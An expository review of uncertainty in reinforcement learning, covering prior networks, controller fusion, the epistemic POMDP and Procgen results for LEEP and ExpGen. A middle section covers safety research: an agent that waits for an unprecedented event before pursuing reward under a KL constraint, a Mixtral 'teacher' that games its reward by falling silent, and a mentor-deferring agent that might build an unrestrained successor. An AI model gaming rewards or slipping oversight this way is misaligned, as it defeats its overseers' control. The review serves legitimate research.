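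In a harder version of Cartpole, the pole starts out hanging down, moving the cart carries a penalty of 0.1, and the agent earns a reward only while the pole is upright and centred. Of the methods tested, only the ensemble with fixed priors ever earned a positive return. When the outputs of the fixed prior networks were too small, the agent ended up standing still, and when they were large, it took longer to unlearn them. Fixed priors also made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next, although that comparison averaged only three runs.

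### Choosing the prior

A random network is a convenient prior, but there is little reason to think its assumptions are right. Weng and Li (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that two randomly drawn priors can also be nearly the same. They train the prior networks to differ before the agent starts, then freeze them. Their objective rewards curvature and differences between each member's preferred actions and the ensemble's median, and it penalises large outputs. They report faster learning than with random priors on a chain problem and three classic control tasks. The evidence is thin, with only five runs per task, and the shaded bands in the plots cover only 0.3 standard deviations.

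Curvature matters because random ReLU networks can be almost straight lines over the range of the data. Two points determine a straight line, so data on either side of a gap also fix the prior inside it. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found exactly this failure in a regression test, in which uncertainty collapsed between clusters of data. They replaced the random networks with random functions whose values at two inputs x and x′ have the correlation

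k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length ℓ controls how far from an observation uncertainty is reduced. Under this prior, a single exact observation removes 78% of the variance at a distance of ℓ/2, 37% at ℓ, and almost none at 3ℓ. In the same test, uncertainty now grew with distance from the data. A developer still has to choose ℓ, and the formula assumes that nearby inputs have similar values, which is often false for images.

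Diaz-Bone and colleagues also found that a fixed prior interferes with value learning. Since both sides of the learning target contain p, the trainable network in effect learns from the reward

r + γp(s′, a′) − p(s, a)

If r is 0, γ is 0.99 and the prior outputs 1.2 in the next state and −0.4 in this one, the network trains on a false reward of about 1.59. The DEVOTE algorithm avoids this by using separate networks to learn the task's value, cancel the prior and carry uncertainty back from later states. In a test on Cartpole, this separation made the uncertainty estimates better at identifying unfamiliar states and tracking the actual errors in value. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if an agent measures uncertainty by how well plain regression has fitted some random functions, that measure probably shrinks too fast to support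 exploration over many steps. It proposes using an ensemble of value functions instead, which should learn at about the same pace as the agent's main one.

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, places the prior on the data instead of the network. The algorithm samples synthetic observations from a chosen base distribution, mixes them with the real ones using random weights, and trains a single network on the mixture. On average, the synthetic observations carry a share (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n) of the weight, where n is the number of real observations. With α = 1, this share is 100% before the first real observation and 2% after 98. One network trained this way solved DeepSea, a version of the grid problem above, up to N = 50, and its learning time grew roughly as N¹·⁴⁵. Developers can build what they know, such as the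 usual size of rewards, into the base distribution. This helps in practice but makes comparisons with random priors less fair.

### A policy to fall back on

A prior can also be a policy, which the agent follows where it has not learned anything better. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, combined a learned policy with a conventional hand-written robot controller. Each proposes an action as a normal distribution, with means μ_π and μ_c and variances σ²_π and σ²_c. The robot samples its action from their normalised product, whose mean is

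μ = (μ_π σ²_c + μ_c σ²_π) / (σ²_c + σ²_π)

Suppose the policy outputs a speed of 1.0, while the controller outputs 0 with variance 1. If the policy's variance is 4, the fused mean is (1 × 1 + 0 × 4)/5 = 0.2, close to the controller's output. If the policy's variance is 0.25, the mean is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The policy's variance comes from an ensemble of ten agents and grows when their outputs diverge.

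Rana and colleagues trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on real robots without further training. Path efficiency in the table is the success rate weighted by how short the robot's route was, with a maximum of 1.

| Test | Controller alone | Policy alone | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, training arenas: path efficiency | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Navigation, unseen arenas: path efficiency | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
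| Real office, two routes: travel time | 274 s and 277 s | collided on both | 135 s and 117 s |
| Real robot arm: goals reached | 98.2% | 78.6% | 98.2% |

In the familiar arenas, adding the controller did not worsen the policy's performance. In the office, the robot using both avoided the collisions the policy had on its own and took at most half as long as the controller alone. Fusing the two also sped up training, and the learned policies eventually outperformed the original controllers by 116% on navigation and 282% on the arm task. However, the office test covered only two routes, and both controllers had been carefully tuned to be safe everywhere.

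### When the fallback is wrong

Rana and colleagues repeated the navigation training with worse controllers. With a controller that acted at random, the agent learned nothing in the available time. One that headed straight for the goal still sped up learning, but it ignored obstacles, so it could not serve as a safe fallback.

The controller's confidence mattered as much as its skill. Its variance was supposed to come from sensor noise, but a minimum set by hand usually determined it instead. Learning failed when the standard deviation was too small, because the controller then overrode the policy everywhere. It also failed at values above 1, which left the controller with almost no influence. The fusion rule cannot detect when a confident controller is wrong. It also averages confident proposals that conflict, so if the policy steers left around a pillar and the controller steers right,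 the robot drives into the pillar.

The policy's uncertainty estimate was unreliable early in training, when all ten networks output values close to zero and so appeared to agree. Rana and colleagues suggest using randomized prior functions to fix this.

Another common method keeps the agent near a reference policy by subtracting a penalty from its reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the reference. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that reference policies learned from demonstrations can make training slow and unstable. A reference policy with too little variance in states the demonstrators never visited could cause this by itself. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²). If their means differ by 0.5, it is 0.125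 when σ² is 1 and 1,250 when σ² is 0.0001. An agent that tried a slightly different action in one of those states would then receive a very large penalty. Rudner and colleagues obtained much better results with non-parametric reference policies, which predict directly from the stored demonstrations.

### Too permissive a prior

A reference policy can also permit too much. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have commonly penalised divergence from a base model trained to imitate human text. They hope this will keep the model from doing anything a person would not do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this constraint is weakest in novel situations.

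Suppose that trusted people never take a certain action, but an imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is an excellent copy, because the divergence of the people from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people. Imitation training makes the first of these divergences small, but does not ensure that an agent close to the imitator is also close to the people.

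Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the first action that would send an email to the White House. Every hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until E and then predicts the actions of a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Until E happens, no amount of data can distinguish the two, just as trips in the first lift left the variance for the second at 1. If the twin's program is Δ bits longer, it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward almost without limit, with a total divergence of about Δ bits. Δ is small when E and the reward function are both simple to describe.

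More training data barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events that are unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model, tested part of the argument. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was how positive a student's replies sounded to an automatic rater. Mixtral also played the student and served as the base policy. Each conversation had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the base policy. With 20 nats, the agent used much of the budget early to switch to saying nothing. Staying silent then used little more, because silence is a simple pattern to predict. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's transcripts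 better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose, even though the divergence per token was lower.

This is good evidence that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that its base model fails to rule out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that policies with near-maximal reward are simple, an assumption the theorem's more alarming conclusion also requires. Their ideal imitator also cannot be computed.

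Keeping a policy close to a base model can also fail for a reason unrelated to novelty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the policy more useful. The reward models tested in the paper appeared light-tailed, which is some reassurance about those models but not about other sources of reward.

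One participant in the forum thread *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and hardly restricts a model's long-term plans. That fits the silent teacher, whose penalty came mainly from the switch. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, raises a different objection, arguing that imitation stops being useful once people want an AI to do things they could not do themselves. For example, it is reasonable to reward a win at chess even if the person would never have played the winning moves. This counts against making the imitator stricter, but it does not solve the penalty's problems.

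### Pessimistic priors

Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives two actions 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator uses 60% and 10%. With the remaining 30% probability, it asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, so an agent within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it may have to ask for help often in unfamiliar situations.

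Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build pessimism into the agent's prior over rewards. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from a new scheme but, as far as it knows, could lose a lot. If it assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected value falls to −1. With L = 999, a q of 0.2% is enough to trigger this.

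Osband and colleagues' agent explores an unknown room because some member of its ensemble predicts a reward there, while Ebtekar and Cohen's agent stays out because its prior allows for a disaster. The two agents may have the same data and act differently only because their priors differ.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that their agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all times. They also proved that, if L is large enough, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never triggers a given simple event unless a mentor has already done so. This restraint blocks harmful new events, but it also blocks beneficial ones, including any achievement beyond the mentors' abilities. The agent is uncomputable in its exact form, and it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

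## Why doubt should improve generalisation: the argument

An agent that becomes less confident in a new situation benefits only if it then acts differently, and better. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that it can, and that standard training does not teach it how. Their argument has four steps:

1. Limited training data fit many possible environments, which differ in situations the agent has not met.
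2. At test time, the agent does not know which of these environments it is in.
3. Something that matters to its decisions is therefore hidden from it, even if it can see the complete state.
4. When something is hidden, the best policy generally remembers what has happened so far and adapts. The best policy without a memory generally has to randomise.

Standard training treats the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state contains everything relevant to the next action. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and needs no memory, so an agent gains nothing by learning any other kind.

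Limited data can fit many environments, and Young's proof shows that more data of the same kind may never be enough to identify the real one. This limit comes from the data, so it applies even if a neural network keeps no list of possible environments. A network that has learned one interpretation of the data has not ruled out the others.

The paper's main example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. The map always marks the right enclosure, and the robot can learn to read all its training maps perfectly. Following the map therefore beats peeking in every training zoo, so standard training teaches the robot to follow the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads only 85% of them correctly, it would do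 better to peek.

The robot can see the whole map, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. It is only unsure how to read the map. If it trains on enough zoos, it might read more than 95% of new maps correctly, and it should then follow the map.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a formal decision problem, the epistemic POMDP (partially observed MDP). Let D be the training data, M a candidate environment, and P(M | D) the posterior probability of M. Each episode begins with a random draw of one environment from the posterior. The agent acts in that environment until the episode ends, without learning which one it is:

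- state: (M, s)
- observation: s only
- starting probability: P(M | D) ρ_M(s₀)
- transition probability: T_M(s′ | s, a), with M unchanged
- reward: r_M(s, a)

Here ρ_M, T_M and r_M are the starting distribution, the dynamics and the rewards of environment M. M has the same actions and discount factor as the original task. A candidate environment is a complete set of rules, not a single level. In the zoo example, each candidate is a different way of reading maps that agrees with all the training zoos.

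The central proposition is that a policy's return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, provided that the prior is right:

J_po(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M. If the prior is right, meaning that the true environment is a random draw from it, then the best policy in the epistemic POMDP has the highest expected test return of any policy. The proof is short, because a policy's return in the epistemic POMDP and its expected test return are the same average of J_M(π) over environments. The result depends mostly on the assumption about the prior, and the results about what the best policies look like are more informative.

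Researchers have long used similar models for agents that learn while they act. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) classes the epistemic POMDP as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the standard model of this kind, but focused on performance at test time. The epistemic POMDP also resembles meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks to adapt quickly to another. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) explains that the task really varies in meta-reinforcement learning, while here there is one true environment and the variety exists only in the agent's beliefs. A developer can therefore sample tasks for meta-learning directly, but has to construct the candidate environments for an epistemic POMDP from the training data.

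### Guessing a label until it is right

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument in a simple case by turning image classification into a reinforcement learning task. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent has to guess again for the same picture.

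The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest value. On new pictures, it either got the label right immediately or repeated the same wrong label at every step. Two variants matched the DQN in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely. In a blog post also titled *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) describes the same failure in a maze, where an agent that walks into a wall keeps walking into it.

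Suppose that the candidate environments leave three possible labels for a new picture: coat with probability 0.6, pullover with 0.3 and shirt with 0.1. The average costs of six policies are:

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Repeat "coat" for ten tries | 4 |
| Sample the labels uniformly | 2 |
| Sample in proportion to probability | 2 |
| Sample in proportion to the square root of probability | 1.68 |
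| Guess "coat", then sample uniformly | 1.2 |
| Try the labels in order of likelihood | 0.5 |

Repeating "coat" incurs no penalty 60% of the time and a penalty of 10 the other 40%. The best possible policy for the task is to try the labels in order. The penalty is then 1 if the picture shows a pullover and 2 if it shows a shirt, so the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. After "coat" fails, the agent raises its probability of a pullover to 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

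An agent without a memory cannot tell its first try from its fifth. If it guesses label y with probability q_y every time, it makes 1/q_y − 1 wrong guesses on average before it hits y. Its expected cost is therefore

Σ p_y / q_y − 1

where p_y is the probability that y is right. This is smallest when q_y is proportional to √p_y, which here means guessing coat 47.3% of the time, pullover 33.4% and shirt 19.3%. The cost is then (√0.6 + √0.3 + √0.1)² − 1, or about 1.68.

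Sampling labels in proportion to their probabilities leads to 3 − 1 = 2 wrong tries on average, the same as sampling uniformly. Proportional sampling tries the unlikely label so rarely that it fails many times in a row when that label is the right one. Limiting the number of tries reduces this disadvantage. If every episode stopped after ten tries, the average number of wrong tries would be 1.62 for square-root sampling, 1.67 for proportional sampling and 1.97 for uniform sampling.

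Osband and colleagues' method of following one randomly chosen ensemble member for a whole episode does worse than any policy in the table. If each member always predicts one label, the method's penalty over ten tries is 5.4, because it sometimes picks an unlikely label and repeats it for the whole episode. The method can still be worthwhile for an agent that has thousands of episodes ahead and can learn from the bad ones. Ghosh and colleagues note that a policy that explores less thoroughly is preferable when only one test episode counts.

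This argument depends on the agent having more than one try. With a single guess, the task is ordinary classification, and the best answer is "coat", with an average penalty of 0.4. Square-root sampling would average 0.6. It beats repeating "coat" only when there are at least three tries, and with exactly three the difference is small, 1.19 against 1.20. The agent is equally unsure of the label in every case, but its doubt changes the best action only if it can act again after a mistake.

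### Learning from a wrong answer

Having a memory does not by itself teach an agent to use its failures. Once an agent labels every training picture correctly at the first attempt, it has no more failures to learn from in training. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on language agents, similarly argues that a suitable policy always exists, so the important question is whether the training signal can teach a policy to use its beliefs as its uncertainty resolves.

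Language models are a useful test because each new word depends on all the text so far, so they already have a memory. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to models that reason step by step. In its example, four equally likely answers lie at the ends of a branching tree. A policy that commits to one route finds the right answer a quarter of the time. A policy that learns whether each attempt was right can turn back and try another branch, so it always finds the answer eventually. In a tree of depth d, the policy that commits succeeds with probability 1/2^(d−1). *ECHO* proves a similar result. For every d, there is a task of d steps in which a policy that uses its beliefs always succeeds, while one that ignores them succeeds with probability at most 1/2^(d−1), which is one in 1,024 for d = 11.

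These results are for the tasks that most favour adaptation, which are not typical. Wrong attempts in the tree also carry no penalty. A policy that chose branches at random and could turn back would also find the answer eventually, as blind sampling does in the guessing task.

A more serious limitation is that the model needs a signal that its answer was wrong. Rewards are not available at test time, so Zhang and colleagues rely on the trained model to estimate its own progress. If that estimate is as mistaken as the answer, nothing will prompt the model to try something else. Even so, their algorithm, BARL, outperformed standard training on several mathematics benchmarks and used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. How often a model reconsidered its reasoning did not correlate strongly with its accuracy.

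Training for a single correct answer can also make a language model repeat its mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained small models this way on mathematics problems, then told them to try again after each wrong answer. When a model got a problem wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time in nearly 70% of cases. They then trained models on episodes of up to five attempts, with "try again" as the only feedback. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of problems solved within five attempts from 79.7% to 88.5%. However, they scored the model trained on single attempts on five independent answers, and the model trained on multiple attempts on five attempts with feedback, so feedback during the test may explain part of the gain.

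Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, tested both kinds of model under both conditions and reached the opposite conclusion. They used a model of the same size on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. When given eight attempts with feedback after each, the model trained on single attempts did about as well as those trained on several. One reason may be that GSM8K leaves little room for improvement. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' experiments, scores on that dataset rose only from 93.0% to 95.3%.

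Another likely reason is that the feedback gives little information. Remembering a failure is not much use unless the failure narrows down the possibilities, as when ruling out one of three labels leaves two. Ruling out one number as the answer to an arithmetic problem leaves countless others.

### When doubt makes no difference

If one policy is best in every candidate environment, the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in. For example, if every labelling rule that fits the training data assigns the label "coat" to a picture, the agent should answer "coat", and hedging would only lower its return. Likewise, the delivery robot doesn't need to know the colour of any door upstairs if its route is the same whatever the colours are.

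It is not enough for a policy to be best in nearly every candidate. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal with a probability as close to 1 as one likes and still do worse on average than choosing actions at random. Suppose that a shortcut gains the delivery robot 1 in 99% of candidate environments, but in the other 1% it leads to a staircase, where the robot falls and loses 1,000. The usual route earns 0. The shortcut's expected return is

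0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01

Choosing between the two routes by coin flip would earn about −4.5, which is bad but better than always taking the shortcut.

In the workshop version of their paper, Ghosh and colleagues write that, in general, an agent can safely ignore which candidate it is in only if its policy is optimal in every candidate. They are warning about what can go wrong, and the requirement has exceptions. If the agent gets only one guess, for example, "coat" is the best choice even though it is wrong in 40% of the candidates.

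Doubt also helps little when training has taught the agent nothing relevant. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns long division and then has to navigate. No learning algorithm can make up for such a mismatch. A doubtful agent could still explore the new task from scratch, but it would not be generalising from its training.

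### Actions that are best on average and best nowhere

When an agent is unsure which environment it is in, the best action may be suboptimal in every candidate environment. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the agent can fail if it works out the best policy for each candidate and then chooses among these policies.

Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel for someone who is equally likely to work in office A or office B. Going straight to the right office earns 10, and going to the wrong one earns 0 and ends the episode. The robot can also stop at reception and ask, which takes time and reduces the reward to 9. If the robot knew the right office, the best policy would be to go straight there, and asking would waste time. Because it doesn't know, going straight to either office earns 5 on average, while asking earns 9. Asking is worthwhile only because the robot is unsure, so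 a plan made for a known environment would not include it.

A hedge can work without gathering any information. If leaving the parcel on a shared desk between the offices always earned 7, it would also beat going straight to either office, even though it would again be the best action in neither candidate. Peeking through the windows of the zoo is another action that is useful only under uncertainty, since a robot that could read the map perfectly would have no reason to do it.

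However, asking reduces the return if the robot is already more than 90% confident of the right office. At 95% confidence in office A, going straight there earns 9.5 on average, so the robot should not stop at reception. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* also notes that exploration at test time has a downside. An agent will ask too often if it underestimates its accuracy, and will fail to ask when it should if it is overconfident.

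### Hedging and indiscriminate randomness

The best policy without a memory is often random, and there are two common ways to add randomness to an ordinary policy. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability ε. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a reward bonus proportional to the policy's entropy. Neither method accounts for what the agent is unsure about, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that such policies can do arbitrarily worse than the best one.

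Suppose the delivery robot has to make 20 turns that it knows well. At each one it chooses between two corridors, and a wrong turn ends the episode. It then reaches three unmarked doors, one of which is correct, and it can try them any number of times. The robot should make the 20 turns without randomness and vary its choice only at the doors. An ε-greedy robot with ε at 10% makes a wrong turn 5% of the time, so it reaches the doors with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A robot that chose uniformly at every turn would reach them about once in a million episodes. A robot with no randomness would always reach the doors, but without a memory it might keep trying the same wrong door forever.

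The right amount of randomness therefore depends on the agent's epistemic uncertainty in each state. Ghosh and colleagues describe a maze agent that moves deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explores at random in those where it is less sure. A single entropy bonus for all states cannot produce this behaviour, because it does not depend on the posterior.

In some tasks, a general entropy bonus does give the right policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning solves a certain class of partially observed problems, and they expect it to suit tasks in which the goal is uncertain. In the guessing task, an agent that maximises expected reward plus entropy chooses each label with probability proportional to exp(reward). If the reward for label y is ½ ln p_y, these probabilities are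 proportional to √p_y, which is the best policy without a memory. But this requires a reward that already contains the agent's beliefs about the labels, and the ordinary training reward, which is 0 for the right label and −1 for the others, does not contain them.

Randomness can also protect against changes in the environment. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that, with a suitably modified reward, the maximum-entropy method maximises a lower bound on the worst return over a certain set of altered rewards and dynamics. However, the alterations in this set may differ from those that remain possible given an agent's training data.

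### Wrong priors and fatal mistakes

The proposition linking the epistemic POMDP to test return assumes that the prior is right. To see what a wrong prior can do, suppose that the agent still believes in probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but that the true frequencies are the reverse: 0.1 for coat, 0.3 for pullover and 0.6 for shirt. The average costs become:

| Policy | Prior right | Prior reversed |
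|---|---|---|
| Repeat "coat" for ten tries | 4 | 9 |
| Sample in proportion to the square root of believed probability | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| Sample uniformly | 2 | 2 |
| Try the labels in believed order of likelihood | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Hedging in proportion to doubt is now worse than uniform guessing, because the agent's doubt is misplaced. Trying the labels in order is less sensitive to this error. Its loss can never exceed 2, since each failed guess eliminates a label whatever the agent believed beforehand. This limit no longer holds if the prior rules out the right label entirely. For example, an agent that considers only coats, pullovers and shirts may never guess "dress", however often its other guesses fail.

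Trying again also requires the agent to survive its first mistake. In the zoo, a robot that misreads the map can go on to the next enclosure, unless it enters the lions' enclosure first and is destroyed. Remembering the failure can't help it then, so the outcome depends on its first action.

The epistemic POMDP can account for such dangers. The possible staircase makes the shortcut a bad choice even though the shortcut is harmless in 99% of candidates. The shortcut is worth taking only if the probability of a staircase is below about one in a thousand. However, the objective is the average return over the posterior, so uncertainty about the environment counts the same as any other risk. If the penalty for falling were only 50, the shortcut would have an expected return of 0.49 and the robot would take it.

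Some designers may want more caution than that. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) replaces the plain average over the posterior with a measure of risk, such as the average over the worst 10% of cases. If the penalty for a fall is 50, the shortcut would score −4.1 by this measure, and the robot would keep to its usual route. But the robot would also turn down some gambles that raise its score on average.

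Neither objective protects an agent from dangers that its approximation of the posterior leaves out. Exact Bayesian planning is usually intractable, because there are too many combinations of states and beliefs, and the agent has to recalculate its beliefs at every new state (*EUBRL*, 2025). Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, therefore uses a small ensemble. If an agent drew four environments from the posterior, an environment with a probability of 1% would be missing from the sample 96% of the time. Planning with that sample, the agent would take the shortcut to the staircase, even if its prior was right.

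## Does doubt improve generalisation? Experiments on unseen game levels

Ghosh and colleagues tested their argument on Procgen with LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). A LEEP agent acts more randomly where its policies disagree. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduced a later method, ExpGen, which replaces the random actions with a policy trained to explore. The ExpGen agent solved many more unseen mazes.

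### How LEEP works

LEEP approximates the posterior over environments with four samples:

1. Draw levels at random from the 200 training levels, with replacement, to make four overlapping sets. A set of 200 draws contains about 127 different levels, because some come up more than once.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.
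3. During training, penalise each policy πᵢ for differing from the combined policy π, by subtracting α KL(πᵢ ‖ π) from its objective. The experiments used α = 1.
4. Form the combined policy by taking, for each action, the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescaling:

π(a | s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σ_a′ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′ | s)

The combined policy plays the test levels. Suppose it reaches a junction with four exits in a new maze. Two of its four member policies choose left with 97% probability, one chooses right and one chooses up with the same probability, and each gives 1% to every other direction. The maximum rule gives left, right and up about 33% each, and down 0.3%. Averaging the policies would give left 49%, right and up 25% each, and down 1%. If all four had favoured left, either rule would have given left 97%. LEEP therefore randomises mainly where its members disagree,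 which a general entropy bonus can't do. But it has no memory, so it can't rule out a direction that has already failed.

Ghosh and colleagues proved that this kind of joint training finds the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments if the penalty is large enough. The penalty weight the proof requires grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million when γ is 0.999. The practical algorithm also penalises the KL divergence, whereas the theorem penalises its square root. The proof is therefore a reason to try the design, but it does not guarantee that the version they ran is optimal.

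### LEEP's results and what produced them

Ghosh and colleagues chose Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps there. They compared LEEP with PPO plus an entropy bonus over five runs of 50 million steps. On unseen levels, LEEP did clearly better on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. It matched PPO on BigFish and varied less from run to run. Its generalisation gap was smaller in all four games.

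They also trained both methods on only 50 Maze levels. PPO's return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP did not collapse in this way.

On Maze, an ensemble trained without LEEP's disagreement penalty beat PPO but did not match LEEP, so having several policies accounts for only part of the gain. Averaging the policies also did worse than taking the maximum. Distral, a method for learning several tasks at once, uses a similar penalty but trains each policy on its own task instead of an overlapping sample. It learned the training levels faster than LEEP but did not generalise as well.

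It is not obvious why the maximum rule should beat averaging. In the guessing task, sampling uniformly and sampling in proportion to probability led to the same average number of wrong guesses. The difference may arise during training. At the junction above, averaging would penalise the two policies that agree by 0.60 nats each and the other two by 1.24 each, whereas the maximum rule penalises all four by 0.98. Averaging therefore pushes the other two harder towards the pair that agrees, which may remove some useful disagreement.

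### ExpGen: explore when the ensemble disagrees

Random actions are a slow way to search a maze, since an agent that picks directions at random keeps undoing its own steps. Zisselman and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to explore. Its reward ignores the task and depends only on how much the current screen differs from earlier ones in the same episode:

r(sₜ) = log ‖sₜ − s′‖

Here sₜ is the current image, shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels, and s′ is the second most similar image from earlier in the episode. An agent that stands still or retraces its steps sees near-copies of old images and gets little reward. The policy has a memory and learns to avoid the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward.

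ExpGen also trains an ensemble of ten ordinary policies to maximise the task reward. On a test level, each of these policies samples an action. If enough of them choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploring policy for a few steps and then checks the ensemble again. The number of steps is random so that the agent doesn't alternate forever between a state where the ensemble agrees and one where it doesn't. ExpGen explores at test time, unlike EDE, a method by Jiang and colleagues that uses uncertainty to guide exploration during training.

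With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of unseen mazes, against 66% for LEEP, the previous best. On Heist it solved 74%, against LEEP's 45%. The table gives average scores on unseen levels after 25 million training steps. The "blind" column shows the score of an agent that cannot see the screen. IDAAC trains the agent to ignore irrelevant details of a level.

| Game | Blind | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC |
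|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Jumper | 3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| BigFish | 1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 37.0 |

LEEP scored poorly outside its original four games. On Miner, where the player digs through dirt, it scored 1.9 even on its training levels, while PPO scored 11.3. LEEP hardly learned the game, so its poor score on new levels is little evidence about generalisation. Ghosh and colleagues chose the penalty weight by searching on Maze, and the same weight may be too strong for other games. Across all 16 Procgen games, LEEP beat PPO only on Maze, Heist and BigFish at this training length. On Dodgeball it overtook PPO after 50 million steps, scoring 4.6 against 3.7, which agrees with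 the original result.

ExpGen's gains are also concentrated in a few games. Zisselman and colleagues chose the number of matching votes required separately for each game. The threshold was 6 of 10 on Maze, 8 on Heist and BigFish, and 4 on Jumper. It was 2 on seven other games and 1 on the remaining five, including StarPilot. A threshold of 1 switches exploration off, because some action always gets at least one vote, so ExpGen's higher score on StarPilot must have another cause, perhaps the use of ten policies instead of one. A developer with a new game would also have to tune the threshold before the agent could benefit.

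### Why the ability to explore carries over

ExpGen rests on a finding about the exploring policy alone. Zisselman and colleagues trained some policies to explore and others to earn the task reward, then measured how much of each policy's training return it lost on new levels. With 200 training levels, the losses were:

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained for task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
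| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

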